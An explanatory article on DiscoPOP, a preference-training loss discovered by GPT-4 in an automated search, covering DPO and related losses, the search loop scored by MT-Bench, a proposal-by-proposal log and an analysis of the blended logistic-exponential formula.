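# DiscoPOP: the log-ratio modulated preference loss found by a language model

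## How a loss function trains a model on preference pairs

DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization) is a loss function for training language models on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan et al., 2024) introduced it after a search in which GPT-4 wrote the candidate losses. A loss function assigns a number to a model's behaviour on a training example, higher for worse behaviour, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower that number. DiscoPOP belongs to a family of losses that take the same input and differ only in the curve they apply to it.

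Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is the best-known member of the family. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) describes DPO as simple and computationally efficient, though iterative versions, which add a separate preference model, score higher on academic benchmarks.

### Pairs, policy and reference model

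A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, gives a short example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue", and the rejected answer is "green". Real answers are often several paragraphs long, and the rejected one may be only slightly worse. The comparisons are collected before training starts, often on answers that other models wrote. Methods that learn from such a fixed collection are called offline preference optimization.

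Training uses two models: the policy, which is the model being trained, and the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. The starting point is usually an SFT model, a pretrained model that has had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Given a prompt, each model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which for a long answer is hundreds of units below zero. In *zephyr-gemma-dpo-faithful*, a third party's DPO run on the SFT model and preference data that Lu and colleagues used in their search, the average log-probabilities after training were −388 for chosen answers and −476 for rejected ones.

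Raw figures like these mostly reflect how long an answer is and how ordinary its wording. The losses in this family therefore compare the policy with the reference model on the same answer, and then compare the two answers with each other. Write π for the policy's probability of an answer given the prompt, and π₀ for the reference model's. The log-ratio difference is

ρ = log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

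The two models are identical when training starts, so ρ is 0 for every pair. It becomes positive when the policy's probability of giving the chosen answer has risen relative to its probability of giving the rejected one.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that even when ρ is positive, the policy may still give the rejected answer the higher probability, and both answers may have become less likely during training. In the run just mentioned, both kinds of answer were less likely on average than under the reference model. The average log-ratio, multiplied by the constant β (explained in the next paragraphs), was −1.80 for chosen answers and −3.52 for rejected ones, so ρ was positive on average only because the rejected answers had lost more probability. Hugging Face describes this as the typical way DPO works in practice.

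### How DPO turns reward learning into classification

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. First, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Second, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize

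average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Beta is the price of moving. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, spell out the extremes: as β goes to zero the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, and as β goes to infinity it stays at the reference model.

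DPO rests on the fact that the best policy for this objective has a known formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, there to make the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a language model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

and here the difficulty goes away, because Z depends only on the prompt. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, and the Z terms cancel:

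r(chosen) − r(rejected) = βρ

Substituting βρ into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(βρ), the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(βρ), which equals log(1 + exp(−βρ)). This is ordinary logistic regression for predicting which answer a rater preferred. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss also has no separate KL penalty term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains only implicitly, through the reference model.

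The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Wills and colleagues work out what happens when real preferences do not. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a score difference of 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts a difference of 2 between A and C, which means raters should prefer A 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three figures, even though the ranking is consistent, and a bigger network does not help. Changing the loss while keeping ρ does not solve the problem either, because ρ is a difference between two scores.

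### Any curve will do, within limits

The derivation of βρ does not use the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built on this in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, which applies a scalar function f to βρ for every pair and minimizes the average. They treat the task as binary classification, with the sign of ρ as the prediction. The natural loss is the number of wrong predictions, but this is a step function, flat on both sides, so it gives training no slope to follow. Statisticians have long replaced the step with curves that have a slope, and each of these curves can serve as f for training on preference pairs.

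| Loss | Method | f(βρ) | Slope at βρ = −2 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared | IPO | (βρ − 1)² | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| Exponential | none at the time | exp(−βρ) | −7.39 | −1 | −0.14 |

SLiC stands for Sequence Likelihood Calibration and IPO for Identity Preference Optimization. The exponential loss, one of the two losses that DiscoPOP combines, comes from AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from the 1990s. Tang and colleagues listed it as having no counterpart in preference training.

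The forms of SLiC and IPO in the table differ from the originals. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which applied SLiC to human preferences, had no reference model inside the hinge. It compared the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers, required a fixed margin between them, and added a separate term that rewarded the policy for reproducing a target answer. Liu and colleagues later added the reference model, which gives the form above. IPO first appeared as the squared difference between ρ and a constant, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it. With that constant set to 1/β, the two versions differ only by a scale factor. Methods also differ in more than f, and *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* sorts them by their baseline policy and any extra regularizer as well as by their loss.

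### The slope as a push

Training never uses the height of f, only its slope. For one pair, a gradient step moves the parameters in proportion to

−β × f′(βρ) × ( ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) )

where f′ is the slope of f and ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing here. The bracket is the same whatever the loss: it is the direction that increases ρ. The slope supplies a weight and a sign. Where it is negative, the pair pushes ρ up, and a steeper slope pushes harder. A slope of zero takes the pair out of training for the time being, and a positive slope pulls ρ back down.

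A pair with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let β be 0.05. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −380 and the rejected answer −440. Some way into training, the policy gives them −388 and −472. Then:

- The log-ratio of the chosen answer is −388 + 380 = −8, and that of the rejected answer is −472 + 440 = −32.
- ρ = −8 + 32 = 24, so βρ = 1.2.
- The policy's implied probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(1.2), about 0.77.
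- The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−1.2)), about 0.263, down from 0.693 at the start of training.
- The slope at βρ = 1.2 is −0.23, against −0.50 at the start. Per unit of ρ, that is −0.23 × 0.05, or about −0.012.

So DPO still pushes this pair apart, at a little under half the original strength. The exponential loss has a slope of −0.30 here. The hinge loss has a slope of zero because the pair has passed the margin at βρ = 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same coefficients for SLiC, with a full push until the margin is met and none after it. The squared loss has a slope of +0.4, so it would narrow the gap again.

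A pair on which the policy has moved equally far in the wrong direction has a ρ of −24. Its DPO slope is −0.77, so it counts 3.3 times as much as the first pair. Under the exponential loss, it counts 11 times as much. These ratios matter more than the absolute slopes because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient.

The example also shows how a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same ρ of 24 gives a βρ of 12, where the logistic slope is about six millionths. DPO would have almost stopped updating the policy on this pair long before ρ reached 24. Liu and colleagues split β into two constants, one for the KL penalty and one for the scale inside the loss.

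### What the tail of the curve does

When ρ is large, the policy already separates the answers well, and the logistic loss flattens but keeps falling. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identify a problem with this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, the loss is lowest when ρ is infinite, which means the rejected answer has probability zero, whatever the value of β. Often an answer wins every comparison only because there are so few. An answer that raters prefer 80% of the time will easily win all of two or three. Their IPO loss avoids the problem by using a squared loss with its minimum at a finite value, βρ = 1. In practice, training stops long before ρ becomes infinite, and they acknowledge that early stopping reduces the problem.

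The loss curves are more alike near the start of training. Tang and colleagues expand f around ρ = 0 and find that two terms matter. The term in the slope f′(0) pushes ρ up, and the term in the curvature f″(0) holds it near zero. The ratio of curvature to slope sets how strong this restraint is for a given β. The ratio is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and 1/2 for the logistic loss, so in its early steps DPO behaves roughly like IPO with half the β. They also show that the restraint acts only on the answers in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is measured over the answers the policy itself would produce. In their experiments, the two changed together while the policy was close to the reference model but stopped doing so as it moved away.

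Tang and colleagues compared choices of f by training policies on a summarization task with each loss over a range of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the results. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The peaks were about equally high but occurred at different settings, near β = 1 for the squared loss and mostly near β = 10 for the others. In a second test, which used the language model PaLM-2 to judge 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β seemed to matter more than the choice of f. Although these results come from one task and one group, they are a reason for caution about comparing losses at a single β, which can favour whichever loss has its best setting nearby.

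### Convexity

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth curve, this means the slope never decreases from left to right.

All four losses in the table are convex in ρ. The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as ρ rises, while the hinge loss goes flat at βρ = 1 and the squared loss turns upward there. Tang and colleagues require every f to slope downward at ρ = 0, so that training starts by raising ρ. If a convex loss always falls, its push never gets stronger as a pair improves, and it is strongest on the pairs the policy gets most wrong. None of these losses makes the training problem convex in a neural network's parameters.

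In the *zephyr-gemma-dpo-faithful* run, the average βρ on held-out pairs was 1.72. A pair with exactly that value has a DPO loss of 0.16, but the average loss was 0.45. βρ had the wrong sign for about a quarter of the pairs, and because the loss curve is convex, those pairs raised the average loss more than the well-separated pairs lowered it.

Lu and colleagues are nearly right to describe the losses that came before theirs as "manually crafted convex loss functions". One exception is the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(βρ))², which Tang and colleagues include in a family they present as convex. Its slope is −0.25 at βρ = 0 but only about −0.01 at βρ = −5, so the pairs that the policy gets most badly wrong have little effect on training. That can be useful when some of those pairs are mislabeled, and the Savage loss has proved robust to outliers in ordinary classification. In the summarization experiments,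 it kept the policy about as close to the reference model as the logistic and exponential losses did.

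## How GPT-4 searched for a new loss

The losses described so far differ by a line or two of code. Sakana AI, where two of the DiscoPOP authors worked, says preference training suits an automated search because of this. A language model can write a new loss in a few lines of Python, and a script can then train a model with it and measure how good that model is.

Earlier searches for learning algorithms mostly fixed the space of candidates in advance, such as the weights of a neural network or expressions in a small purpose-built language. Lu and colleagues let GPT-4 write candidate losses in ordinary Python, so nobody had to design the space, and GPT-4 could draw on whatever its training data contained about loss functions. Sakana AI compares GPT-4's role to mutation in an evolutionary algorithm, because GPT-4 receives earlier candidates with their scores and produces a variant.

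### The loop

A run of the search is one long conversation between GPT-4 and a script.

1. The system prompt casts GPT-4 as a machine learning researcher who is testing loss functions for RLHF. It sets out the reply format, includes the DPO loss as an example, and states that β is 0.05 and that the goal is to maximize a "fitness" score.
2. The first message gives the code of four human-designed losses, each with its fitness.
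3. GPT-4 replies in JSON, a structured text format, with three fields: "thought" (the reasoning behind the next attempt), "name" and "code".
4. The script runs a unit test on the code. If the test fails, the script sends back the error message and asks for another proposal.
5. If the test passes, the script trains a language model with the new loss, always from the same SFT model.
6. The trained model answers the questions of the benchmark MT-Bench, and GPT-4, now acting as a judge, grades the answers. The average grade is the fitness.
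7. The script sends the fitness back and asks for the next loss.

The cycle repeats until it reaches a set number of proposals or the results stop improving.

The four losses in the first message were the logistic loss of DPO (fitness 7.8875), the hinge loss of SLiC (7.88125), the squared loss of IPO (7.84) and a pairwise version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO (7.603). KTO scores the chosen and the rejected answer separately, each against an estimate of the KL divergence. The exponential loss was not on the list, so GPT-4 had to get it from elsewhere. The system prompt encouraged this with the line "You are deeply familiar with binary classification losses from the literature", followed by an instruction to be creative and refer to earlier work.

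GPT-4 could write a wider range of losses than the formulas in the previous section cover. Each function it wrote took four numbers per preference pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model. The function had to return one loss value per pair, but it did not have to combine the four numbers into ρ, and it could include extra constants. Some proposals ignored the reference model in places, and others used averages over the whole batch.

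After a successful training run, GPT-4 received only a single numerical score as feedback, without a training curve, sample answers or a breakdown by question type. By default, the conversation kept all earlier proposals and scores in chronological order.

### What the fitness score measures

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench to compare chatbots on open-ended requests. They wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The second turn builds on the first. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A math question asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, then for an x that makes the expression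 zero. The value at x = 2 is zero, so a model can use its first answer to answer the second question.

For the scores used here, GPT-4 grades each answer separately. The scale is 1 to 10 according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page, but 0 to 10 according to Lu and colleagues. The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 grades, one for each of two turns on 80 questions. One extra point on one answer raises the score by 0.00625, and DPO's 7.8875 corresponds to 1,262 points out of a possible 1,600.

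In *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), LMSYS, which made the benchmark, reported scores of 8.99 for GPT-4, 7.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 6.00 for the open model Vicuna-7B, and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model with no fine-tuning for chat. So three of the four losses that GPT-4 started from already gave a 7-billion-parameter model a score close to GPT-3.5-turbo's.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. It was weaker on math. In 20 trials with a plain prompt, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut this to 3. GPT-4 was fairly resistant to padding. When the researchers lengthened 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, it preferred the padded version in 2 cases,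 whereas GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each did so in 21. Zheng and colleagues also warn that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between two models, which this search had to detect.

The score also depends on chance, because the trained model samples its answers. The example MT-Bench command in Lu and colleagues' released code generates only one set of answers per model.

A measure that needed less computation would have been hard to find. Loss values can't be compared across different loss functions. Another candidate is accuracy on held-out preference pairs, meaning how often ρ has the right sign, but Lu and colleagues found that it did not correlate closely with MT-Bench scores. Of the four losses whose training curves they plot (DPO, SLiC, PADLL and LRML), LRML had the worst accuracy.

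### The training run inside each step

Lu and colleagues started from the published recipe for Zephyr 7B Gemma, a chat model from Hugging Face that had the best MT-Bench score of any 7-billion-parameter model when it came out. The recipe first turns Google's pretrained gemma-7b into the SFT model zephyr-7b-gemma-sft. It then applies DPO to Argilla DPO Mix 7K, a set of about 7,000 preference pairs drawn from three larger collections and filtered for highly rated chosen answers. For each candidate, the search replaced DPO in this last stage and left everything else alone:

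- β stayed at 0.05 and the learning rate at 5e-7, with the AdamW optimizer and a cosine schedule.
- Training updated all the model's parameters and went through the data twice.
- Eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each handled two pairs at a time and accumulated eight such batches, so each update used 128 pairs. That makes roughly 100 updates in all.
- One run took about 30 minutes.

Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses. Training took half an hour per loss, which comes to about 50 hours on one eight-GPU machine, not counting MT-Bench. That is little compute for research on language models, and it was possible only because preference training is short. The drawback was that every loss had to use settings chosen for DPO, including its β, so the earlier caution about comparing losses at a single β applies here.

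### One run, proposal by proposal

Lu and colleagues published the full log of one run, with GPT-4's reasoning and code and the score of each loss that was trained. Of the 18 proposals in the log, four failed the unit test. Only one of the 14 that reached training scored higher than DPO's 7.8875.

| No. | Proposal | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic loss with a fixed margin | 7.709 |
| 2 | Logistic loss with a margin that varies by pair | 7.519 |
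| 3 | Logistic plus hinge loss | 7.738 |
| 4 | The same sum, with weights of 2 and 0.5 | 7.856 |
| 5 | Logistic and hinge, with a mix that depends on ρ | 7.669 |
| 6 | Square of the logistic loss | 7.601 |
| 7 | Focal loss (extra weight for hard pairs) | 7.841 |
| 8 | Logistic loss with ρ divided by 2 | 7.869 |
| 9 | Label smoothing | invalid |
| 10 | Label smoothing, corrected | 6.425 |
| 11 | Decaying weights within a batch | 7.872 |
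| 12 | Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL) | 7.941 |
| 13 | PADLL with a margin | 7.613 |
| 14–16 | Two triplet losses and a margin loss | invalid |
| 17 | Margin loss applied to each answer separately | 7.525 |
| 18 | Logistic loss scaled by distance from the reference model | 7.331 |

GPT-4's search looks less impressive when its code is read alongside the scores than it does in its "thoughts", which read like notes from a competent researcher. GPT-4 borrowed the margin from support vector machines and the focal loss from object detection, and it usually explained the last score before choosing the next step.

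The code for the first proposal subtracts a margin of 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β, so βρ shifts by only 0.005. In the DPO run described in the previous section, βρ averaged 1.72 on held-out pairs, so the margin loss is practically the same as DPO. Yet it scored 7.709 and DPO scored 7.8875. The gap of 0.18 almost certainly comes from chance in training, answering and grading, and it is twice the amount by which the best loss in the search beat DPO. GPT-4 had no way to detect this and treated the score as reliable. It also wrote that the margin loss had beaten the hinge and IPO losses, when both had scored higher.

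The eighth proposal divides ρ by a "temperature" of 2. GPT-4 attributed the proposal's score of 7.869 to better-calibrated probabilities. Halving ρ inside the logistic loss has the same effect as halving β, so the proposal was DPO with β = 0.025.

GPT-4 made two failed attempts at label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards (say) 90% confidence instead of 100%. The first averaged the loss over the batch and returned one number where the unit test expected one per pair. The second passed the test, but it averaged a term that pulls σ(βρ) towards 0.9 with a term that pulls it towards 0, so the loss was lowest at 0.45. Since 0.45 is below one half, training slightly favoured the *rejected* answers. The fitness fell to 6.425, the lowest of the run. GPT-4 wrote that label smoothing might not suit RLHF and moved on. The unit test could catch a wrong output shape but not wrong mathematics,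 so the low score counted against label smoothing even though the run had never properly tested it.

The next proposal was meant to give more weight to the policy's recent decisions. An offline dataset has no such decisions, and the code actually weights pairs by their position in the batch. With two pairs on each GPU, the weights are 0.47 and 0.53. The loss is therefore nearly DPO at half the scale, and AdamW largely cancels a change of scale. The proposal scored 7.872. GPT-4 interpreted this score as a sign that emphasizing recent samples can help, and suggested making the decay depend on how well the policy handles each pair. It reasoned that pairs the policy gets badly wrong could be outliers or errors.

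That suggestion became PADLL, which gives half weight to pairs with a negative ρ. Its fitness of 7.941 was the best of the run, and its total score over the 160 answers was 8.5 points higher than DPO's. The run's one success therefore came from a misreading of the previous experiment. This need not matter for a search, because a loss can be good even if the reasoning that led to it was wrong, and it is sensible anyway to give less weight to pairs that may be mislabeled.

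The thirteenth proposal casts more doubt on PADLL's score. GPT-4 added a margin of 0.2 to ρ, which again is tiny after multiplication by β. Except at the very start of training, when every ρ is close to zero, the new loss differs noticeably from PADLL only on pairs with a ρ between 0 and 0.2. Yet it scored 7.613, 0.33 lower than PADLL. GPT-4's explanation was that the margin was too harsh on pairs near the boundary. It seems more likely that chance had raised PADLL's score or lowered the new one.

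Some of the weaker proposals also had structural faults. In the second, the varying margin cancels ρ whenever both models give the chosen answer the higher probability, so these pairs contribute nothing to training. The last proposal multiplies the loss by the policy's distance from the reference model. The two models are identical when training begins, so the product starts at zero, its lowest possible value.

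LRML, the loss that became DiscoPOP, does not appear in this log. The fifth proposal resembles it because both use a sigmoid of ρ to shift weight from the logistic loss to a second loss, which is the hinge in the fifth proposal and the exponential in LRML. This resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other. Lu and colleagues also plot the progress of a second run and label four of its losses: a smoothed hinge, an "exponential log loss", an equal mix of exponential and logistic (CELL), and the Adaptive Quantile Loss (AQL). LRML is not among these labels either, but CELL shows that GPT-4 was combining exponential and logistic losses in that run.

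The same figure shows the published run as a series of six labeled improvements ending with PADLL. The series starts from GPT-4's first proposal and leaves out the four losses in the prompt. The first five steps did not improve on DPO.

### The pilot on image classification

Lu and colleagues first tried the loop on a smaller problem, classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. GPT-4 proposed losses for training ResNet-18, a small classifier. Each training run lasted five epochs, and a loss's fitness was the trained network's accuracy on validation images.

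Here the search went much as its designers hoped. GPT-4 began by adding label smoothing to the usual cross-entropy loss and tuning a temperature setting. It then tried a squared-error loss, which improved accuracy, and combined the two ideas for another sizeable gain. The best three losses also beat cross-entropy in longer, 100-epoch runs on ResNet-18 and two other network architectures. This is better evidence of real improvement than anything in the preference log, because gains from a lucky five-epoch run would not have carried over to other networks.

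The pilot also served to test the search procedure itself:

- **Fitness feedback.** When GPT-4 did not receive the scores, its losses were worse and it stopped refining earlier ideas.
- **Sampling temperature.** Settings of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which control how random GPT-4's output is, gave similar results.
- **Context.** It made little difference whether the conversation held every proposal in order or only the top few, sorted or unsorted. The same went for keeping or dropping the "thoughts" and the invalid code with its error messages.

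The results on temperature and context are averages over three runs. Of the three comparisons, the one without feedback is the most informative, because it tests whether GPT-4 used the scores or merely listed losses it remembered. GPT-4 evidently used them on CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether it could do the same on MT-Bench, because the scores of two nearly identical losses could differ by 0.18 there, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on preference training. They also gave plots of training and validation accuracy from the CIFAR-10 runs to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and they suggest exploring richer feedback of this sort in later work.

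Sakana AI reports that the team tried Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 as well as GPT-4 as proposers, and that all three could generally write suitable losses. The team chose GPT-4 to see what a leading model of the time could do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that using a closed model makes the search costly and hard to reproduce.

### How LRML became DiscoPOP

From the hundred or so losses, Lu and colleagues catalogued seven that did well on MT-Bench. DBAQL, a blend of logistic and exponential losses, came first with 7.978. PADLL was third, and LRML, the loss they named DiscoPOP, was sixth with 7.916, ahead of only the Policy Focused Loss. They therefore did not choose DiscoPOP simply by taking the top scorer from the search.

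Lu and colleagues trained models with the catalogued losses and compared them on other tasks: single-turn dialogue, summarization and writing positive film reviews. They judged that PADLL and LRML did consistently well. They chose LRML, citing its performance and "unconventional properties", and then named it DiscoPOP. Their abstract says the discovery happened "without (expert) human intervention", which fairly describes how GPT-4 wrote the losses. But experts chose among the losses after seeing the results of the later evaluations, so those evaluations are no longer a fully independent test of the winner.

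## The formula and what the blend does

DiscoPOP gives every preference pair both the logistic loss of DPO and the exponential loss, and adds the two with weights that depend on ρ:

loss = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) × exp(−βρ)

The modulation weight σ(βρ/τ) sets the share of the exponential loss, and the logistic loss gets the rest. The temperature τ is 0.05. The search used the same value for β, so the two cancel and the weight is σ(ρ). All the numbers in this section assume β = 0.05.

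### From GPT-4's code to the formula

GPT-4's function has seven lines of arithmetic:

1. `pi_logratios = policy_chosen_logps - policy_rejected_logps` takes the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.
2. `ref_logratios = reference_chosen_logps - reference_rejected_logps` does the same for the reference model.
3. `logits = pi_logratios - ref_logratios` subtracts the second result from the first. These are the four terms of ρ, grouped by model instead of by answer, so `logits` is ρ.
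4. `log_ratio_modulation = torch.sigmoid(logits)` is the modulation weight, σ(ρ).
5. `logistic_component = -F.logsigmoid(self.beta * logits)` is −log σ(βρ), the DPO loss.
6. `exp_component = torch.exp(-self.beta * logits)` is the exponential loss.
7. `losses = logistic_component * (1 - log_ratio_modulation) + exp_component * log_ratio_modulation` adds the two with their weights.

Lines 1 to 3 and the expression in line 5 come from the DPO example in the prompt. GPT-4 added lines 4, 6 and 7. Line 4 contains neither β nor τ. Lu and colleagues added both to the formula so that the loss would work properly at other values of β. At β = 0.05, the formula and the code give the same result.

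Sakana AI says GPT-4 also wrote the comments in the code. The comment above line 4 describes a mixing coefficient "based on the log ratio magnitudes", which is not what the line computes. A weight based on magnitude would be the same for a ρ of 30 and a ρ of −30, but the sigmoid puts almost all the weight on the exponential loss for the first and on the logistic loss for the second. The paper does not include GPT-4's "thought" for this proposal, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 worded the comment loosely or wrote a different loss from the one it intended.

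Two of the paper's printed equations have sign errors, but Equation 5 is correct and matches the code. Equation 4 has σ − 1 where it should have 1 − σ, which makes the logistic part negative. A pair with a ρ of −10 would then have a loss of about −0.974, and the loss would keep falling as the pair got worse, so training would push the policy further towards the rejected answer. Equation 27, in the appendix, has an extra minus sign that turns the exponential loss into exp(βρ), which grows as a pair improves. At a ρ of 10, this loss is 1.649 instead of 0.607. The errors are almost certainly typos, since neither version would have trained a usable model.

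### Values of the loss

| ρ | βρ | Modulation weight | Logistic loss (DPO) | Exponential loss | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −34 | −1.7 | under 0.00001 | 1.868 | 5.474 | 1.868 |
| −10 | −0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.974 | 1.649 | 0.974 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.576 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.474 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 34 | 1.7 | over 0.99999 | 0.168 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

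The last row is close to the average held-out pair in the *zephyr-gemma-dpo-faithful* run. The DiscoPOP loss rises with ρ for a short stretch around zero, which the next section explains, but the rows are too far apart to show it.

The switch between the two losses is abrupt. The modulation weight goes from 1% to 99% as ρ goes from −4.6 to 4.6, a narrow range for log-probabilities that run to hundreds. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token chosen answer a probability about 2% higher than the reference model does, and nothing changes for the rejected answer, the pair goes from an even mix to 99% exponential. Lu and colleagues describe DiscoPOP as a loss that "adaptively blends" its two components, which fits the start of training, when every ρ is zero. Once the policy has moved away from the reference model, nearly every pair is trained almost entirely on one loss or the other.

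The exponential loss grows without limit as ρ becomes very negative, but its modulation weight shrinks faster, so their product approaches zero. When ρ is well below zero, the weight is roughly exp(βρ/τ), and multiplying it by the loss, exp(−βρ), gives exp(βρ(1/τ − 1)). With τ at 0.05, 1/τ − 1 is 19, so the product shrinks very fast as ρ falls. Any τ below 1 would eventually have the same effect.

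Another way to write the loss is as DPO plus an extra charge:

loss = log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) × [ exp(−βρ) − log(1 + exp(−βρ)) ]

The bracket is always positive, so the DiscoPOP loss is never below the DPO loss. The extra loss is negligible for badly misranked pairs (those with a strongly negative ρ), peaks at about 0.23 when ρ is near 2.5, and then fades towards zero. Beyond the peak, raising ρ reduces the extra loss, so DiscoPOP pushes ρ up more strongly than DPO does for these well-ranked pairs.

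### How hard each pair pushes

When ρ is far enough from zero, the modulation weight hardly changes with ρ, so DiscoPOP has the slope of whichever loss dominates the blend. On misranked pairs, that is the DPO loss. At βρ = −0.5, the slope is −0.62, compared with −1.65 for the exponential loss alone.

On well-ranked pairs DiscoPOP pushes harder than DPO. The exponential loss has a slope of −exp(−βρ), and the logistic loss has that same slope divided by 1 + exp(−βρ). So the advantage over DPO is a factor of 1 + exp(−βρ):

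- at βρ = 0.5 the slopes are −0.61 and −0.38, a factor of 1.6;
- at βρ = 1.7 the factor is 1.18;
- at βρ = 3 it is 1.05.

DiscoPOP therefore differs from DPO mainly on pairs that the policy has only recently begun to rank correctly. On pairs that the policy already separates widely, the two losses are nearly the same. DiscoPOP also has the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found in DPO, since DiscoPOP's loss on a pair is lowest when ρ is infinite.

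Adding the exponential loss makes training less focused on errors than it is under DPO, which is odd because the exponential loss alone focuses on them more. In the earlier worked example, the pair with a ρ of −24 had 3.3 times the weight of the pair with a ρ of 24 under DPO, 11 times under the exponential loss, and 2.6 times under DiscoPOP.

The exponential loss usually does the reverse. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) explains its sensitivity to outliers by showing that minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the sum of squared standardized residuals of a logistic regression. For a preference pair, if the policy's implied probability that the chosen answer wins is p = σ(βρ), the error is 1 − p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The squared standardized residual is therefore (1 − p)/p, which equals exp(−βρ). When p is 0.01, the exponential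 loss is 99 and the logistic loss is 4.6, so a few mislabeled pairs can dominate training with the exponential loss but have much less influence with the logistic loss. DiscoPOP switches the exponential loss off when p is this low.

The exponential loss worked without GPT-4's blend in earlier summarization experiments, where it was applied to every pair. Its best win rate was slightly higher than those of the other losses, though Tang and colleagues, who ran the experiments, caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

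Lu and colleagues read the blend somewhat differently. They write that the exponential term dominates as ρ goes to infinity and that this "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". The exponential term does dominate there, but the quoted claim is misleading if it means that widely separated pairs get more of the training signal, because the exponential slope shrinks as ρ grows and so does its advantage over DPO. The extra emphasis falls on small positive differences. For ρ going to minus infinity, they write that the logistic loss "can handle moderate differences well". Differences at that end are large and negative, though, and the logistic loss helps there because its slope never gets steeper than −1, so no single pair can dominate a batch.

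### The six other losses

The six other losses in the catalogue mostly use the same parts. In the table, L, E and H stand for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. The formulas follow GPT-4's code at β = 0.05. The last column shows how strongly a pair with ρ = −24 affects the model's update relative to one with ρ = 24.

| Loss | Formula | Relative push |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, for comparison | L(βρ) | 3.3 |
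| DiscoPOP | (1 − w) L(βρ) + w E(βρ), with w = σ(ρ) | 2.6 |
| CELL | ½ L(βρ) + ½ E(βρ) | 7.7 |
| PADLL | 0.9 L(βρ) if ρ ≥ 0, otherwise 0.45 L(βρ) | 1.7 |
| AQL | q L(βρ) + (1 − q) H(βρ), with q ≈ σ(0.025 − βρ) | 6.8 |
| AQFL | r L(βρ) + (1 − r) H(βρ), with r = σ(0.1 × distance of ρ from m) | varies with the batch |
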